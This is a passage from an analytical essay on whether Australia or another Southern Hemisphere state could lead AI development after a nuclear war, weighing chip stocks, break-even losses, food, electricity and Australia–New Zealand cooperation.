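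| Brazil | Short for up to a fifth of people | Hydro, at risk from drought | Own oil and ethanol | 30,000 | A few thousand | Low | Adapting, with training possible in theory |
| Iceland | Enough | Hydro and geothermal | Imports all of it | 25,000 | Very few | High | Running, perhaps adapting |
| Singapore | Imports nearly all of it | Imported gas | Refines imported oil | 60,000 | Many | Moderate | Adapting, while food arrives |
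| Indonesia | Too little | Coal, gas and geothermal | Partly its own | 5,000 | Some | Low | Adapting, after a medium-sized war |
| South Africa | Far too little | Coal, with a weak grid | Makes some from coal | 6,000 | Some | Low | Adapting, after a medium-sized war |
| Solomon Islands and Vanuatu | Enough | Mostly diesel | Imports all of it | Almost none | Almost none | Low | Running a small model |

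Some news articles give a worse outlook for New Zealand's food. Coda Story cites a table by the writer Mark Lynas in which 68% of New Zealanders are dead after two years of nuclear winter. That figure matches Xia and colleagues' result for a scenario in which farmers slaughter all their animals, which New Zealand's farmers would have good reason not to do.

Australia has the clearest lead in research talent. It is the only Southern Hemisphere country on The Economist's list of the ten countries with the most top AI researchers, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). The list is based on where first authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, work, so it doesn't measure a country's ability to keep thousands of chips running.

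All of these states import their AI chips, and foreign companies own or rent many of their largest data centres. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the AI activity of companies headquartered in a country from the activity on its territory. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but Swiss territory to only one. They link Vietnamese companies to one position and Vietnamese territory to four. Neither kind of link by itself gives a government control. Most of the southern states resemble Vietnam, since the machines on their territory have foreign owners.

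Government machines are too small to make up for this. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists Gadi, a supercomputer at Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, with 16 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to about five H100s. Petrobras's computers in Brazil are the main exception.

The states differ most in food, fuel and exposure to attack. Differences in electricity matter less, because today's chips need so little of it. Cheap power is not much of an advantage in peacetime either. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models the trade in AI computing across 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because chips are the main cost and have a world price. A war that stopped chip production would end that world price, and the ability to power and repair chips would matter much more than it does now.

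### The case for southern leadership

The argument that a southern state could lead has four premises: the great powers lose nearly all their AI capacity, the southern state keeps its own, it can use that capacity, and it chooses to. All four have to hold after the same war. If each were 70% likely and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%.

A war violent enough to ruin AI computing in the United States and China would also make fuel, spare parts and political order scarcer in Australia. So if the premise about the great powers is true, the other three premises are less likely to be true.

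### How much would the United States have to lose?

The share of its chips that the United States would have to lose to fall level with a southern state is:

break-even loss = 1 − (southern chips ÷ American chips)

If the United States had 15 million H100-equivalents and a southern state had 200,000, the break-even loss would be about 98.7%. The table uses better numbers than these round ones. The American figures assume a 72% share of the world total, except in mid-2026, when the share is slightly higher. The last two rows assume that world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

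| Basis | American chips | Southern chips | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 15 million | 200,000 | 98.7% |
| Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million | 12.3 million | 50,000 (Australia) | 99.6% |
| Epoch AI's world total for the end of 2025 | 14.4 million | 50,000 (Australia) | 99.7% |
| Extrapolation to mid-2026 | 24 million | 50,000 (Australia) | 99.8% |
| End of 2027, with one full Western Downs building | 97 million | 380,000 (Australia) | 99.6% |
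| End of 2027, with all of Nvidia's planned 2 GW | 97 million | 1.85 million (Australia) | 98.1% |

The world total in the second row comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The mid-2026 row uses Epoch AI's finding that the United States took 78% of new AI computing in the first half of the year, reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). That row's figure may still be too low. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives figures that imply a world total of about 44 million in July, though they may include sites still under construction.

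Using McKinsey's 1.8% share for Australia instead would give a break-even loss of 97.5%, but that share probably counts data centres of every kind. The states in the comparison table have 182,000 chips combined, close to the 200,000 in the first row, so the United States would have to lose about 98.7% of its end-2025 stock to fall to their combined level.

Australia's building boom would hardly change the result, because the United States is building too. A full building at Western Downs would multiply Australia's stock by more than seven but leave the break-even loss about where it is now. The numbers can also change within months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, one supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, 40 times Australia's estimated stock.

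Bombs alone would probably not destroy 99.7% of American chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. If all of them were in the United States and an enemy destroyed every one, the country would still have 28% of the world total, or 5.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. That is more than a hundred times Australia's stock. Even one surviving campus could keep the United States ahead of Australia. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 14 times as many as Australia.

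The premise is more plausible if it means usable computing. Undamaged chips are useless without electricity, people who can operate them and someone with the authority to decide what they do:

usable chips = chips × share undamaged × share with power × share with staff × share under effective control

For illustration, suppose 30% of the 14.4 million chips are undamaged, 5% of those have power, 20% of those have staff, and a government or company has effective control of 30% of what remains. About 13,000 chips would be usable, a quarter of Australia's stock. The largest single loss is 95%, but the combined loss is 99.9%.

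Multiplying the shares like this is too pessimistic about the United States, because survivors would bring their generators and engineers together at a few good sites. Matching Australia would take about 70 MW, which one modest gas power station could supply, and perhaps a few dozen skilled people.

The losses also differ in how long they last. With no working fabs, a destroyed chip can't be replaced, but an idle one can return to service when the power does. At a 10% annual failure rate, Australia would have about 30,000 of its 50,000 chips left after five years. In the example, 4.3 million American chips are undamaged, and if most of them stayed dry and safe from looters, restarting 0.7% of them would match Australia's total. A southern lead based on American blackouts could therefore end within months of power returning.

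China would also have to lose about 97.5% of its roughly 2 million H100-equivalents before Australia matched it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has more than the 700,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle, Horinger alone has about as many as all of Australia.

### Keeping the southern chips

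Australia, New Zealand and the South American states would probably keep most of their chips during the war itself, because they have too few to be worth targeting with a nuclear warhead. This protection weakens as their data centres grow. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

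Governments could reduce this risk by spreading chips across sites or storing some, which is another reason to expect southern states to run and adapt models instead of training them.

The danger would continue after the fighting stopped. Missile submarines are designed to survive a nuclear war, and one can carry dozens of warheads. None of the states in the comparison table has nuclear weapons. A surviving government, or even a submarine commander whose government no longer existed, could demand food, fuel or the use of a port from these states, and might also demand computing.

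Cotton-Barratt's point about promises applies to Australia. If Australia were about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, it could not convincingly promise never to use that advantage against Russia or China. If either country expected to be helpless in ten years, it might attack with its surviving forces while it still could. A modest lead in running old models would be unlikely to provoke an attack, but a successful effort to build much better models might.

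Pressure on Australia would most likely come from its ally, the United States. Surviving American forces would need ports, fuel and repairs, and the American government, if one survived, would probably regard Anthropic's servers in Queensland as American. Australia might agree to share the servers in return for naval protection. The world's best working AI could then be in Australia but partly under American direction, so it would be debatable whether Australia was leading AI development.

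### Using them

A country that had the machines might still be unable to use them. Their owners could have locked the servers or encrypted the weights, and few local engineers have worked on a frontier training run. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the computing used to train frontier models.

That gap in experience is a serious objection to a southern training programme but not to running or adapting models. Engineers could erase the locked servers and load a stored open-weight model onto them, and teams in Australia, Brazil and Chile have already adapted such models. The premise therefore holds for running and adapting models but is doubtful for training them.

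AI could also help with the shortage of people, which might be its most valuable use. If a hydro station lost its only specialist in turbine controls, an ordinary electrician could describe the fault to a model with access to the station's manuals, and the model could suggest tests in a sensible order. The electrician would still do the work, and the model could not supply a missing part. Its answers might also sound certain but be wrong, so the electrician would need to start with tests that could do no damage and check each answer against the manual.

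The first few servers would provide most of this benefit. Two of them could run a large model for several hundred electricians, nurses and farmers at a time. Another 10,000 chips would let a government attempt a training run, but would not help those workers much. A state could therefore get a large part of AI's practical benefit without coming close to leading AI development.

### Choosing to

A government short of electricity would put food and water first, so most cabinets would reject a year-long training run on 10,000 H100s but approve the two servers that could help several hundred people at once. The training run would draw about 14 MW. If treating and pumping a cubic metre of water takes half a kilowatt-hour and each person uses 200 litres a day, that is enough electricity to supply water to more than 3 million people. The two servers need as much electricity as the water supply for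 about 5,000 people.

Countries with enough electricity would face a less stark choice between pumping water and training an AI model. Australia could probably power both, at least while its coal mines had diesel, and New Zealand would have spare power once its aluminium smelter closed. In both countries, a training run would still compete with other needs for electrical engineers, cooling parts and ministers' attention.

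Peacetime politics gives a little evidence about what Australia would choose. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that AI data centres must produce as much power as they use (Morales, 2026). If developers comply by building power stations beside their data centres, the sites would be easier to keep running after a war. But a government could also send that electricity to a hospital, and the rule suggests that voters already want households to get electricity before data centres do.

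Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that a parliamentary committee supports training frontier models in Australia and reserving some computing capacity for domestic use. A reserve would matter after a war because the government would already have a claim on particular machines and perhaps on people who knew how to use them. But the committee was planning for peacetime, so its support is weak evidence of what a government would do during a famine.

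A government might still train a model if it feared that a surviving rival was doing so. The fearful rush that Cotton-Barratt expects after a nuclear war could happen in Canberra as much as in Washington or Beijing. Fear is probably the most likely reason for a southern state to assign scarce engineers to model training before its people were secure.

### Is there a war of the right size?

A small nuclear war would leave the great powers ahead. After a war that produced 5 Tg of soot, the United States and China could still feed their people, and the United States would have at least a hundred times as many AI chips as Australia. A war over Taiwan could stop chip production, but it would preserve the American advantage. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States.

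At the other extreme, a war that produced 150 Tg of soot could remove the United States and China from the competition for years. It would also end most of the trade that supplies Australia and New Zealand with fuel and spare parts, perhaps including any exchange of grain for diesel with Singapore. Australia would then be ahead of both powers while its own industry declined.

Intermediate wars, which produce roughly 27 to 47 Tg of soot, offer the best chance of a southern lead. Most of the southern states could still feed themselves, and trade around the Southern Hemisphere and through South-East Asia might continue. Some estimates for a war between the United States and Russia fall in this range, so this case is plausible.

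But famine alone would not remove the United States from contention, since it could still feed more than 110 million people after 47 Tg of soot. The bombs would also have to wreck its grid, ports and government. China would have to be crippled in the same war, or it would take the lead. A middle range probably exists, but it depends as much on what the weapons hit as on the amount of soot, so only some wars of the right size would fall into it.

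Even in the 150 Tg case, the United States might recover sooner than the crop models suggest. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asks whether Americans could survive if every crop died at once and trade stopped. That scenario is close to Xia and colleagues' result for American harvests in the second year after 150 Tg, but Richards also examines how long stored food could last and how much food could be made in factories without farming.

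American food stores are lowest in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests. With strict rationing at 2,100 kilocalories a day and no grain for animals or biofuel, Richards calculates that even the September stores would last 685 days:

| Source | Days of food, after waste and spoilage |
|---|---|
| Stored crops | 617 |
| Stored meat, dairy and eggs | 24 |
| Slaughtered livestock | 44 |

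More fishing could add about 30 days, and sugar made from wood in converted ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills could add about 91 days. Together, they would bring the total to roughly 26 months. In December, after the harvest, stored crops alone could last almost 70 months.

During that time, factories would have to start making food without crops. Growing crops under lamps would take almost seven times the electricity the United States produces. Richards's best option is to grow edible bacteria on natural gas, as companies already do to make animal feed. Feeding the whole population this way would take about 16% of the country's annual gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. The bacteria lack some nutrients, so people would also need other foods or supplements. Richards thinks the United States could probably build the factories in time, though with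 little room for error if the disaster came in September.

Richards assumes undamaged infrastructure and an unharmed population, which weakens the result as evidence about nuclear war. A war would destroy gas pipelines, power stations and factories, and fallout from attacks on missile silos could contaminate farms and grain stores in the Midwest. Strict rationing would also need a government that could move grain across the country. For a full-scale attack, the result is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

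However, the United States would not have to feed everyone to regain the lead in AI. A tenth of its people is more than 30 million, which is more than live in Australia. If needs scale with population, feeding them would take about 1.6% of the country's normal gas production, 0.6% of its electricity and $53 billion worth of factories. One region with gas wells, grain stores and a working local government might manage it. If that region also had a large data centre, it could overtake every southern state.

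The stored food would last about two years, so a southern state could count on American weakness for roughly that long. If the factories started up before the food ran out, American engineers could return to other work, including AI. If the factories started too late, the famine would become much worse in the third year, and a southern lead might last a decade or more.

### Pooling between Australia and New Zealand

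Adding New Zealand's chips to Australia's would increase the total by only 6%. The benefit of a joint programme would be having a backup, because a second site in New Zealand would have a different power supply and be out of reach of an electromagnetic pulse over central Australia. If each country had a 20% chance of losing its AI computing within five years, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 4%. The real figure would be higher because both would run short of the same imported parts.

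Australia would have to move some of its chips to the second site to make it useful. Servers holding 5,000 H100s weigh about 80 tonnes and need 7 MW, which a geothermal or hydro station could easily supply. Each country would keep copies of the weights, manuals and software, and engineers in either country could help maintain both sites while an undersea cable still connected them. Training one model across both sites would be much harder, because the chips would have to exchange huge amounts of data over the cable.

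Citizens of the two countries can generally live and work in either one, so engineers could move to wherever governments needed them most. An AI programme could also use the same ships and agreements as the wider cooperation that Boyd and Wilson recommend.

Fuel is the most likely cause of a dispute. If Australia had barely enough diesel for its own farms, it might stop supplying New Zealand, and New Zealand's government could respond by keeping the chips. American forces could also cause a dispute, because New Zealand has banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships since 1987, while Australia would probably depend on American submarines for protection. Before a war, the two countries could agree on how much fuel Australia would send, who would own the chips and whether any foreign military could use them.
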